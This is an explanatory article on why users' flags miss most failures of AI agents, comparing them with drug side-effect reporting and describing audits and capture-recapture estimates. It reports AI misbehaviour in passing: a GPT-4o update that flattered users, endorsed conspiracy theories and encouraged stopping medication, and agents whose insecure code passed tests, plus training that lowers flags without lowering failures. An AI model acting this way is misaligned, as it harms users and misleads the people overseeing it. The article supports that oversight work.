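# Learning from the errors users flag: what sparse complaints about AI agents miss and how to correct for it

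## How an agent's failure becomes a flag

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user by taking its own steps, such as editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Some tasks fail, meaning the result is wrong, incomplete or harmful, whether or not anyone notices. A flag is a user's report that the agent did something wrong, such as a thumbs-down, a complaint or an error report. The company that operates the agent receives the flags, but it learns of other failures only if it looks for them.

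Flags are a form of what researchers call explicit feedback, which users give on purpose. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from behaviour, such as a click or a skipped suggestion. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, draw this distinction and stress how seldom people tell a chatbot what it got wrong. In WildFeedback, a dataset built from about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% contain any feedback, and some of it is as thin as the single word "wrong". (That is a share of all conversations, including those that went well, so it does not give the chance that a failure draws a flag.)

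Even sparse feedback is useful, because users know things about their own tasks that a model grading the output may miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares the revisions that language models make to their own answers with and without a user's comments. On comments from real conversations, revisions made with the feedback resolved the problem at rates 16% to 27% higher than revisions made without it. When a model had failed to improve its answer unaided, a second model acting as judge often failed to recognise the corrected version.

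### Counting and training

Operators use flags in two ways. The simpler is to divide the number of flags by the number of tasks, compare that rate across versions, and investigate when complaints of one kind pile up. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of the new version endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a partly lucky success for user reports, which revealed a problem the company had not caught beforehand. Luck played a part because the behaviour seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming posts. A less dramatic flaw that affected only a small group of users would not have spread like that.

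The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a rule scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely, so the average reward rises over many rounds. If the reward is 0 for a task that a user flags and 1 for any other task, the average reward is 1 minus the share of tasks flagged. Training then lowers that share, whether or not the agent fails less often.

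This loop can take only hours. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has described collecting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version of its agent, distilling them into reward signals, adjusting the weights and producing a new version every five hours. For a smaller model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor said that releasing a version and gathering data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

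Cursor's signals come from user interactions in general, and few operators rely on complaints alone. They usually combine flags with implicit feedback, automated tests, grades from other models and checks by their own staff. Oversight by flags alone is a limiting case, useful to study because it shows the bias in flags when nothing else offsets it. That bias can be serious. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, warn that a plain average of users' ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points off from a system's true quality.

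### Spontaneous reporting in drug safety

Medicine has depended for sixty years on a similar channel called spontaneous reporting, in which clinicians and patients voluntarily report suspected side effects. It is meant to catch reactions too rare to show up before approval, when a company may have tested the drug on as few as 1,500 people. A reaction that affects one patient in ten thousand will probably not show up until doctors prescribe the drug widely.

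The reporting of drug side effects became systematic after thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1956 and that its manufacturer promoted for morning sickness. Reports of babies with malformed limbs began there in 1959, but the manufacturer rejected any connection. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* recounts that an Australian doctor, McBride, wrote to the *Lancet* in 1961 that malformations, which normally affected about 1.5% of babies, had affected as many as 20% of those whose mothers had taken the drug. It was withdrawn from sale in West Germany and Britain at the end of that year, within a week of each other. The *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme*, a British review of the reporting system that followed, estimates that thalidomide caused around 10,000 cases of malformation worldwide.

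Britain then set up a drug safety committee, and on 4 May 1964 its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for prompt reports of "any untoward condition in a patient" that a drug might have caused. Doctors did not have to prove the cause. Dunlop promised confidentiality, and health ministers promised never to use the reports for disciplinary purposes. The reply-paid forms were yellow, which gave the Yellow Card scheme its name. An international programme under the World Health Organization began in 1968 with 10 member countries and, according to *WHODrug*, had 165 by 2019.

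The British scheme began by taking reports from doctors and dentists, added coroners in 1969 and opened to patients only in 2005. It now handles about 60,000 reports in an average year, according to *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*, which Cave wrote as chief safety officer of the British medicines regulator. In the United States, clinicians and consumers can choose whether to report, but a manufacturer that hears of a side effect must normally pass the report on to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most reports come through manufacturers. Of the more than 530,000 that the FDA received in 2008, about 33,000 came to it directly, according to U.S. Pharmacist. The agency's main database for drugs was long FAERS, which is the name often used in the research literature, but the FDA moved the data to a successor, AEMS, on 11 March 2026.

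Even all these reports do not give a rate of harm. Calculating a rate requires the number of people harmed and the number exposed, and a reporting database contains neither. People don't file reports about patients who took a drug and felt fine. Many who suffer a side effect never report it, and some who do report blame the wrong drug. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* states that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs, and it lists publicity and a drug's time on the market among the factors that affect whether an event is reported.

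*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls spontaneous reports irreplaceable for quickly detecting rare, unpredictable reactions that have a strong link to a drug. *Evolving Roles of Spontaneous Reporting Systems to Assess and Monitor Drug Safety* notes that they do much worse with events that are common anyway, such as heart attacks. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a drug prescribed last month.

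### Where the comparison with agents holds, and where it breaks

A thumbs-down resembles a Yellow Card in the ways that matter for bias. Both are voluntary, rest on one person's suspicion, and require some effort from that person for a benefit that goes largely to others. This similarity is a reason to look for the biases of drug reporting among flags, but we would need measurements on agents to know how large those biases are for them.

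Agent operators and drug regulators differ first in the records they have. An operator normally keeps logs of what its agent did, so it knows how many tasks the agent attempted and can reopen any of them, including those that drew no complaint. A drug regulator's own database doesn't cover patients nobody reported on, so it has to turn to medical records or insurance claims that others keep for other purposes. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, a system Anthropic uses to cluster transcripts of conversations with its Claude models and discover how people use them. They expect it to turn up different things from a collection of complaints. To calculate a failure rate, an operator can get the number of tasks from its logs, but only some of the failures, because a log ends where the agent's work ends. For example, it may show that the agent sent an invoice but not that the customer paid the wrong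 amount.

The second difference from drug safety is speed. When Yellow Card reports pointed to seizures among people taking bupropion, the regulator responded in 2001 with better warnings and revised dosing instructions. Sertindole came off the market in 1998 after reports pointed to sudden cardiac death. Neither response changed the molecule, but an operator that retrains within hours changes the agent itself. Flags from Monday and Wednesday may therefore concern two different systems, and the second is partly a product of what users chose to flag about the first, which has no close counterpart in drug safety.

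### Four steps to a flag

Between a failure and a recorded flag lie four steps. The user has to notice the failure, trace it to the agent, and judge it worth flagging, and the operator's system has to record the flag. The flagging chance is the probability that a failure of a given type gets through all four:

flagging chance = P(notice) × P(trace) × P(judge worth flagging) × P(record)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. For example, P(trace) is the chance that a user who has noticed the failure attributes it to the agent. Multiplying the probabilities is therefore exact even if the steps are not independent.

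Two older fields arrived at much the same structure. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a legal dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. In its example, shipyard workers with asbestosis took it for granted for years that a decade of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. A worker first has to see the breathlessness as an injury (naming), then hold the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible (blaming), then ask for a remedy (claiming). Most cases drop out early, and the paper suggests that easier access to the courts may mainly help people who have already got through the early stages.

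Epidemiologists have estimated how many cases are lost along a chain of this kind. For a case of food poisoning to enter the American laboratory count, the patient must see a doctor and give a specimen, the laboratory must test for the right microbe and find it, and the result must reach the health authorities. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2011) used survey figures for the first two steps. Among people with bloody diarrhoea, 35% sought care and 36% of those gave a sample; among people with milder illness, the figures were 18% and 19%. About 13% of the first group and 3% of the second therefore gave a sample, a fourfold difference before any laboratory testing. Estimating actual cases from confirmed ones required a separate multiplier for each microbe, and the correction for missed diagnoses ranged from 1.1 to more than 142.

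For agents nobody has measured the whole chain, so the numbers that follow are invented. Take an obvious failure, say an agent that was supposed to book a flight and booked the wrong day. Let 80% of users notice, 90% of those trace the error to the agent, 15% of those judge it worth flagging, and the system record 93% of what they send:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.15 × 0.93 ≈ 0.10

Out of 1,000 such failures, users notice 800, blame the agent for 720 and choose to flag 108, and about 100 of those flags reach the database. The largest loss comes at the third step, where users weigh the trouble of complaining against what it might achieve. Sharma and colleagues cite research on organisations that models feedback as this kind of trade-off.

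A silent failure is one whose result looks like success to the user at the time, such as a spreadsheet total that leaves out a row. If only the first number changes, from 0.8 to 0.08, the chance of a flag drops to about 0.01, and 920 of every 1,000 cases are lost at the first step. Verifiability is one of four barriers to good feedback that Sharma and colleagues identified from interviews with 16 regular chatbot users. A person who cannot check a result is unlikely to notice that it is wrong. Holding the other three numbers fixed is a simplification, because someone who discovers the missing row a month later may no longer remember who made the spreadsheet, or may be angry enough to complain at once.

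A better flag button affects the third step. If it doubled users' willingness to flag, the chance of a flag would rise from 10% to 20% for obvious failures and from 1% to 2% for silent ones. Obvious failures would still be ten times as likely to be flagged.

The last step can exclude whole groups of people. Until 2005, a British patient who noticed a side effect, blamed the right drug and wanted to report it could not do so directly through the Yellow Card scheme. An agent's feedback form excludes people in the same way if only the account holder can open it.

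### A running example

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks and 6,500 of them fail (all figures in this example are invented). The failures come in four types. The first two are the obvious and silent failures described above. The third is delayed harm, which appears only after the user has stopped watching or judging the task, as when someone exploits a security hole in the agent's code months later. The fourth is harm to third parties, meaning people other than the user, such as a stranger whose private details the agent posts online. In this example, third parties can't flag failures, and the user never does it for them.

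| Type of failure | Failures | Flagging chance | Flags | Share of failures | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 31% | 85% |
| Silent | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 46% | 13% |
| Delayed harm | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 15% | 2% |
| Harm to third parties | 500 | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| All | 6,500 | 3.6% | 235 | 100% | 100% |

An operator who counted only flags as failures would put the failure rate at 235 in 100,000, or 0.24%. The true rate is 6.5%, about 28 times as high. The operator would also misjudge which types of failure are common. Obvious failures make up 31% of all failures but 85% of those the operator hears about, while silent failures, the most common type, look like a minor problem.

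Knowing the overall chance that a failure gets flagged would let the operator correct only the first of these errors. Multiplying every row of flags by 28 makes the total about right, but the operator would then estimate some 5,600 obvious failures when there were 2,000, and 840 silent ones when there were 3,000. The estimate for harms to third parties would stay at zero with any multiplier, although there were 500, because none were flagged.

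## Estimating how many failures are never flagged

To correct a count of flags, an operator has to know what share of failures users flag, which can't be determined from the flags alone. Drug safety researchers have the same problem with reports of side effects. They search for side effects more thoroughly, such as by going through the records of every patient on a ward, and then check how many of the ones they found had also been reported to the reporting system.

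*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the side effects that the search found were missing from the reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. To estimate the number of side effects from the number of reports, you would multiply by about 17 if 94% were missing, by 5.6 if 82% were missing, and by 50 if 98% were. Using the median for a hospital nobody had studied could therefore easily give an estimate three times too high or too low.

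Doctors seem a bit more likely to report a reaction when it is serious, but in the median study in each of three groups, most serious reactions still went unreported. In general practice, the median share unreported was 80% for serious reactions, across five studies, and 95% for reactions of all kinds. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In another 19 studies, which looked at specific serious reactions to specific drugs, it was 85%.

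The searches also miss any reaction that the patient never mentioned and nobody wrote down. It appears in neither the medical records nor the reports, so the calculation leaves it out. The true share of side effects that nobody reports is therefore probably higher than these studies suggest. For agents, the 94% is only an analogy. It is a good reason to expect that many failures go unflagged, but it is not evidence that users flag 6% of them.

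### Why people don't report what they notice

In 1976 the British drug-safety doctor William Inman proposed a list of reasons why doctors fail to report, known as the "seven deadly sins". Later researchers added to it. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, sorted the findings of 65 studies under the expanded list. These were the main reasons:

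| Reason | What it covers | Studies naming it (of 65) | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, not knowing how to report it, or thinking that only serious ones count | 56 | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 55 | 33% |
| Complacency | Belief that drugs on the market are safe and their serious effects already known | 30 | 29% |
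| Diffidence | Fear of looking ridiculous over a mere suspicion | 29 | 27% |
| Insecurity | Belief that nobody can be certain the drug was to blame | 22 | 34% |
| No form | Reporting form not available when needed | 22 | 37% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 20% |
| Indifference | Belief that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 18 | 24% |

The review's 86% figure for ignorance is the share of studies that mention it, not the share of doctors. When the reasons are measured by the share of respondents who gave them, they are much closer together, and a missing form is about as common a reason as ignorance. None of the 65 studies described the people who hadn't answered, which is a particular weakness in surveys about why people don't report.

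Asking about particular cases gets closer to actual behaviour. In *Medical students as adverse drug event managers*, student teams looked for side effects in patients and then asked the doctors in charge why they had not reported them. The doctors agreed that all 65 reactions were worth reporting. They gave 146 reasons for not reporting 56 of them, of which 73 concerned knowledge or attitudes and 72 were excuses. None of the doctors mentioned lawsuits or money.

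Doctors also hold back reports when they think the regulator would learn nothing new. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites research in which 76% of physicians said a reason for not reporting a reaction was that it was already well known, and 71% said that it was too trivial. This is sensible if reports are meant to reveal new problems, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of how often problems occur, because familiar ones are less likely to be reported. Users of an agent may also not report a bug they assume the company knows about, though that is a guess by analogy.

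An agent's users probably resemble patients more than doctors. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* found ignorance to be a reason for not reporting in ten studies, among 11% to 73% of patients, and lethargy among at most 17%. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, and some had heard nothing back after an earlier report. If agent users are similar, telling them that they can complain and that someone reads the complaints may increase reporting more than shortening the form would.

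A survey of this kind can't measure how many failures are lost at the first step to a flag, which is recognising them. Doctors can say whether they know how to recognise a side effect, but they can't report the ones they missed, so someone else has to review the cases to find those.

### A search through 100,000 conversations

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the nearest AI equivalent of an intensive review. Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, with people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts. They took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and attempts to misuse the model, drew 100,000 of the rest at random, and had language models look for failures.

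To label the conversations, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) first tagged each one for 63 possible signals, such as a factual error or a user repeating a request. Opus then read a short summary of those tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. In 79% of these, the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem. It was visible in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed, with the user objecting to one problem and missing another. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system relying on overt reactions would catch just 12% of failures. That seems slightly too harsh, since mixed conversations also contain a reaction, and counting them raises the share to 21%. But a reaction here can be as little as asking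 the same question again, and far fewer users would have pressed a thumbs-down button.

They sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops replying with the problem unresolved |
| Silent mismatch | The model competently answers a question the user did not ask |
| Confidence trap | The model gives wrong information with great certainty and the user accepts it |
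| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The user keeps correcting, and the model keeps producing much the same answer |
| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without admitting it |
| Partial recovery | Someone catches an error, but the fix is incomplete |
| Mystery failure | The user did not get what they wanted and no other type explains why |

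The walkaway was the most common type. Walkaways, silent mismatches and confidence traps each outnumbered all the visible failures. Only ten conversations were labelled mystery failures, but Potts and Sudhof told the labelling model to use that category sparingly and to prefer any other type that fitted even partially. Those instructions would produce a low count, so the count is weak evidence for their view that the list has few blind spots.

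"Invisible" in this study is broader than "silent" as defined earlier. The confidence trap and the silent mismatch are silent failures because the result looks like success to the user. Someone who walks away, however, may have noticed that the answer was useless and not bothered to say so. A better feedback form might get that person to complain, but not someone who believed a wrong answer.

Visibility also varied with the subject. Software development had the strongest association with visible failures, probably because code that doesn't run gives the user evidence and many of those users are experts. Silent mismatches clustered in creative writing, and confidence traps and contradictions were associated with factual subjects. An operator who compared subjects by complaints alone might wrongly conclude that the model is worst at programming, because programmers are better placed to catch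 its mistakes.

### How much weight the 79% can bear

The labels come from language models, and nobody checked them at scale against human readings. Potts and Sudhof report that Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed closely on whether and how a conversation failed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But both models were reading the same summary of tags, so this mostly shows that they interpret summaries alike. When they read the actual conversations, kappa fell to 0.62 overall and to 0.16 for the walkaway, the most common type.

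The underlying tags were less reliable for errors than for user reactions. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the model, but 0.49 for whether there was a factual error and 0.46 for false confidence. The lower agreement on errors matters because an invisible failure is counted only if the labeller spots an error that the user didn't mention.

A labeller may see failures where the user was content, or miss problems that only the user could know about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the judge mentioned earlier chose between a corrected answer and an uncorrected one. On real conversations, it picked the corrected answer only 34% of the time when a large model had written both, and 54% when a small model had. Choosing between two answers is a different task from labelling a conversation, but these results raise the same worry that a labeller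 may misjudge what counts as a failure for the user.

Still, the share of failures that are invisible is less sensitive to labelling errors than the failure rate is. Suppose half of the 49,368 conversations labelled as invisible failures were actually fine. The failure rate would drop from 63% to 38%, but invisible failures would still make up 65% of all failures.

A more serious problem is that 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. Someone who asks one question, reads a bad answer and leaves has no later message in which to object, and WildChat records no other reaction, so the failure is almost bound to be invisible. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. That is probably the better starting point for an agent that works with a user over many turns, although even there the user may leave before reacting to the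 last answer.

A single fad may well have pushed up the 63%. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a follow-up covering May 2023 to July 2025, found that 4,335 of its 26,958 conversations used variations of one viral recipe for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. The recipe seems mostly to have failed, and it spread in 2023, within the period of the first study.

WildChat's answers came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single-message conversations and had four newer models answer the same questions: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Some problems, such as drifting off topic, nearly vanished. But Sonnet gave more than the user had asked for in 28% of answers, up from 17%. The overall drop is good evidence of progress, although Opus was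 partly grading itself.

They also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures are still invisible. This part of the rerun shows very little, because no user saw the new answers or could react to them. It is still unknown whether people catch a larger or smaller share of the mistakes that better models make. Users may stop checking when there are fewer mistakes, or the remaining ones may stand out.

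### Skilled users make their failures visible

In the follow-up, a language model also rated how skilled each user seemed to be with AI. The share of failures that were invisible was 85.6% among the least skilled users and 22.1% among the most skilled. The most skilled users also ran into failures in more of their conversations (64%, against 24%), apparently because they attempted harder tasks.

An operator who counted only reactions would greatly overestimate how much more often skilled users encounter failures. Out of 1,000 conversations with the least skilled users, about 240 contain a failure, and users react in 35 of those. Out of 1,000 conversations with the most skilled users, 640 contain a failure, and users react in about 500 of those. The most skilled users have less than three times as many failures as the least skilled, but react to about 14 times as many.

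The link between skill and visibility is partly circular. The labelling model rated skill from the same transcripts, treating refining and questioning the answers as a sign of skill and passive acceptance as the strongest sign of low skill. People who pushed back were therefore more likely to be rated as skilled in the first place. Potts and Sudhof found that skill still predicted visibility after they allowed for conversation length and task difficulty, but that doesn't remove the circularity. Measuring skill outside the conversation, for example with a test, would remove it.

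### How often users give feedback at all

The earlier figure of under 4% for WildFeedback comes from Sharma and colleagues, who count feedback in 38,992 of 1.02 million conversations (3.89%). *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives 12.8%, mainly because it counts only conversations with several turns (148,715 of them), where the user had a chance to respond. About 9% of those contained dissatisfaction. GPT-4 labelled the conversations, and its agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was moderate (a kappa of 0.50), but the humans agreed with each other only slightly more (0.54).

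A looser definition of feedback gives a much higher figure. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 77 of 223 conversations that one of its authors read by hand, about a third. In most of the 101 instances of feedback, the user rephrased a request or asked for clarification. The user pointed out that something was wrong in only 31.

None of these figures measures the chance that a user flags a failure, but a study of a coding assistant inside Google comes closer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers through about 36,000 turns. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%). A language model found negative sentiment in about 2,500 turns (7%), in messages such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!"

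Even if all of those 200 clicks had been thumbs-down on annoying answers, the button would have captured only about 8% of the annoyance. The real share must be lower, because some of the clicks were thumbs-up. This is the best available hint of how many people who notice a problem flag it, at least among professional programmers at one company. It leaves out people who were annoyed but typed nothing, and people who never noticed the problem.

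The users who rate answers may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that users choose whether to rate an answer and may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or badly.

### Can a better interface fix this?

Sharma and colleagues tried. From their interviews they derived four barriers to good feedback:

- **Common ground:** the model loses track of the goal, and the user restarts or gives up instead of correcting it.
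- **Verifiability:** the user cannot easily check the answer, so skips the check.
- **Communication:** the user knows that something is off but can't put it into words, and the model doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness:** the user writes too little to act on, such as "try again".

The five interviewees with little experience of complex tasks often just abandoned the conversation. Some hadn't realised they could give feedback, which matches what patients say about reporting side effects.

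The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with tools aimed at these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel in which the model asked what they meant. Twenty people each did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

Their feedback improved on most measures. The share of comments that referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%, and the share specific enough to act on rose from 66% to 91%. Comments more than doubled in length. Clarity didn't improve significantly, and neither did participants' ratings of their productivity or of the finished text. Nine of the 20 participants felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

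This was a small trial, with participants from technology companies and universities who had to spend at least 20 minutes on each task. More importantly for counting failures, it measured the quality of participants' comments, not the share of the model's mistakes they caught. Coders found verifiability problems in around half of the model's responses with either interface.

### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

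Capture–recapture is a way to estimate a total from two incomplete lists. Zoologists invented it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch more and count how many are marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Researchers have applied the method to people since 1949, according to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, which compared laboratory results with the cases reported to the authorities.

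For an agent, the flags can be the first list. Let *A* be the number of failures that users flagged, *B* the number on some second list, and *M* the number on both. If getting onto the second list has nothing to do with whether a user flagged the failure, then the flagged share of the second list (*M*/*B*) should be about the same as the flagged share of all failures (*A*/*N*, where *N* is the unknown total). Rearranging gives:

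N ≈ A × B / M

The running example has 100,000 tasks, 6,500 failures and 235 flags. The operator picks 10% of the tasks at random and checks them for failures, whether or not anyone complained. If the reviewers recognise every failure in the sample (a generous assumption), they will find about 650. On average, 23.5 of those will have a flag. The estimated total is 235 × 650 / 23.5 = 6,500 failures, which is correct.

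It works even though users flag obvious failures far more often than silent ones, because the random audit gives every failure the same chance of appearing on the second list. The price is noise. By luck alone the overlap could easily be anywhere from 15 to 33, and the estimate would then run from about 10,200 down to 4,600. (Epidemiologists often use Chapman's version of the formula, which adds 1 to each count before dividing and subtracts 1 at the end. It behaves better when the overlap is small.)

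An operator with a random audit doesn't need capture–recapture to estimate the total number of failures. Reviewers found 650 failures in a tenth of the tasks, so there are about 6,500 overall, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 6,000 to 7,000. Including the flags makes this estimate worse. The overlap between the flags and the audit is useful for estimating the chance that a failure gets flagged, which is 23.5 out of 650, or 3.6%.

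### When both lists miss the same failures

The method is useful when no random sample is available, as is usually the case in medicine. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* applied it to kidney injuries caused by drugs in France, matching spontaneous reports against a group of hospital patients whom researchers had followed for the purpose. It estimated that the reporting database contained 6.1% of the injuries and the hospital group 75%. The first figure is close to Hazell and Shakir's median.

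*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which used the method at a hospital in Angers, gives the conditions for trusting the result. Both lists must use the same definition of a case and cover the same closed population, place and period. Cases must have an equal chance of capture, the researchers must correctly match the cases that appear on both lists, and the lists must be independent. An agent's operator can meet several of these conditions more easily than a hospital can, since each task has a record to match on, but independence is the hardest to meet.

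Suppose the operator in the example has no audit and uses an automatic error log as the second list. The log catches 1,000 failures, which are half of the obvious ones and none of the others. Users flag 10% of obvious failures, so 100 failures are on both lists. The estimate is therefore 235 × 1,000 / 100 = 2,350, while the true number is 6,500.

The operator has gone wrong by assuming that failures in the log are typical. Users flagged 10% of them, so it looks as if users flag 10% of everything, when the real figure is 3.6%. In general:

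expected estimate ≈ true total × (flagging chance for all failures) / (flagging chance for failures on the second list)

Here that is 6,500 × 3.6% / 10%, or about 2,350. The estimate is too low whenever the second list favours the kinds of failure that users also tend to flag. This will be common, because what makes a failure easy for software to detect (a crash, an error message, a missing file) also makes it easy for a person to notice.

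Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the agent shows a message that it has logged the error and told the engineers, some users will see no point in flagging it. Suppose this halves the overlap to 50 and so cuts total flags to 185. The estimate becomes 185 × 1,000 / 50 = 3,700. This is nearer the truth only because one error has partly cancelled another.

Splitting the failures by type helps somewhat. For obvious failures, the formula gives 200 × 1,000 / 100 = 2,000, which is the correct number. For silent failures, there are 30 flags, no log entries and no overlap, so the formula gives no answer. That is still less misleading than an estimate of 2,350, because it shows the operator which failures can't be estimated from these lists.

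Another remedy is to add a third list. Two lists produce three counts (cases on the first only, on the second only, and on both), and the method uses all three to estimate the total and the two catch rates, leaving none to test whether the lists are independent. Three lists produce seven counts, enough to estimate how strongly each pair of lists is linked. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* did this with three sources of data on a bacterial infection, and also adjusted for age, sex, year and place.

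Adding more lists doesn't help with cases that none of them can catch. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies these methods to deaths in Gaza, describes the basic problem as extrapolating from the cases on at least one list to the cases on none. In the running example, strangers whose details the agent posted online appear in neither the flags nor the error log. An operator could add logs of failed payments and cancelled subscriptions and still not find them. If the lists probably miss some of the same cases, 2,350 is best read as a minimum.

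### Kinds of failure that nobody has flagged

An operator may also want to know whether some kinds of failure haven't turned up yet. If *s* kinds have appeared exactly once in *n* random observations, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about *s*/*n*, so many kinds seen only once suggest that there are more to find.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tests this estimate on software defects, using simulated users because real bug archives show that somebody filed a report but not how many users encountered the bug. On average, the estimate was equal to or slightly above the true value (29.3% against 27.7% in one case), and overestimating is safer than underestimating.

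Because of that limitation, the formula fails when applied to flags. In the running example, users flagged 200 obvious failures, 30 silent ones and 5 delayed harms. No type appears exactly once, so *s* is 0 and the estimated chance of a new type is 0. Users in the example never flag harm to third parties, so this estimate is right for the next flag, but it is too low for the next failure because 8% of failures are of that type.

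Sampling doesn't have to be even to avoid this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves that the chance of meeting an undiscovered failure falls to zero as testing continues, even if testers favour some tasks over others, provided that each task's chance of being tested is at least some fixed fraction of its chance of coming up in normal use. Testers must also recognise failures when they see them. An audit that concentrates on risky tasks can meet the sampling condition, but flags don't because they never include harms to third parties, so collecting more flags won't reveal those harms.

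## Which failures users rarely or never flag

Going through the four steps to a flag often lets an operator predict which kinds of failure users will rarely or never flag. The user may not notice that anything went wrong. They may notice too late, or blame something other than the agent. They may see exactly what the agent did and like it. Or the person harmed may have no way to flag anything.

### The result looks fine

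In the spring of 2026, a personal AI assistant sent its owner an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A malformed character in text the system had collected caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where the program normally kept its notes. The system then had a language model look for themes in those notes. The model misinterpreted the error codes as evidence of a crisis at Hugging Face, and no test or alarm caught the problem.

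*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes this and 21 other incidents in the same system between 9 April and 2 June. The assistant, which Wu designed and runs on a Mac, carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest. It has 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Wu included only failures that persisted while all the automated indicators stayed green. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

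Four of the 22 incidents involved invented content like the platform crisis, though one of these came from a backup script, not a model, that output leftover headings as a weekly review. The largest group, eight incidents, came from forgotten steps or diagnostic tools that didn't work. One new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. Users can question a wrong report, but they can easily overlook a missing one if they weren't expecting it.

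A person found about 70% of the incidents by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. But that person had designed the system and set aside half an hour a week to look for problems, so the figure is weak evidence that ordinary users would flag such failures. Most users wouldn't know what the digest was supposed to contain. The 70% is also a share of only the failures that somebody eventually found, and as Wu points out, it excludes any that were still undetected when the study ended.

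Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the automated checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

Users catch many programming failures because broken code doesn't run, but insecure code usually does. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks (software that lets a language model work as an agent), all using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The tasks called for secure code or for the repair of a known weakness. Of 1,030 usable results, 252 passed the available functional tests but either set off a security scanner or scored high on a formula that estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures. (A second reviewer independently coded 35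 cases, with a kappa of 0.71.)

| Kind of failure | Cases | What the agent did | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48%) | Left out a protection that the task called for | 10.7 |
| Introduction | 52 (31%) | Added a weakness that wasn't there before | 8.0 |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21%) | Added a protection that an attacker could get around | 17.7 |

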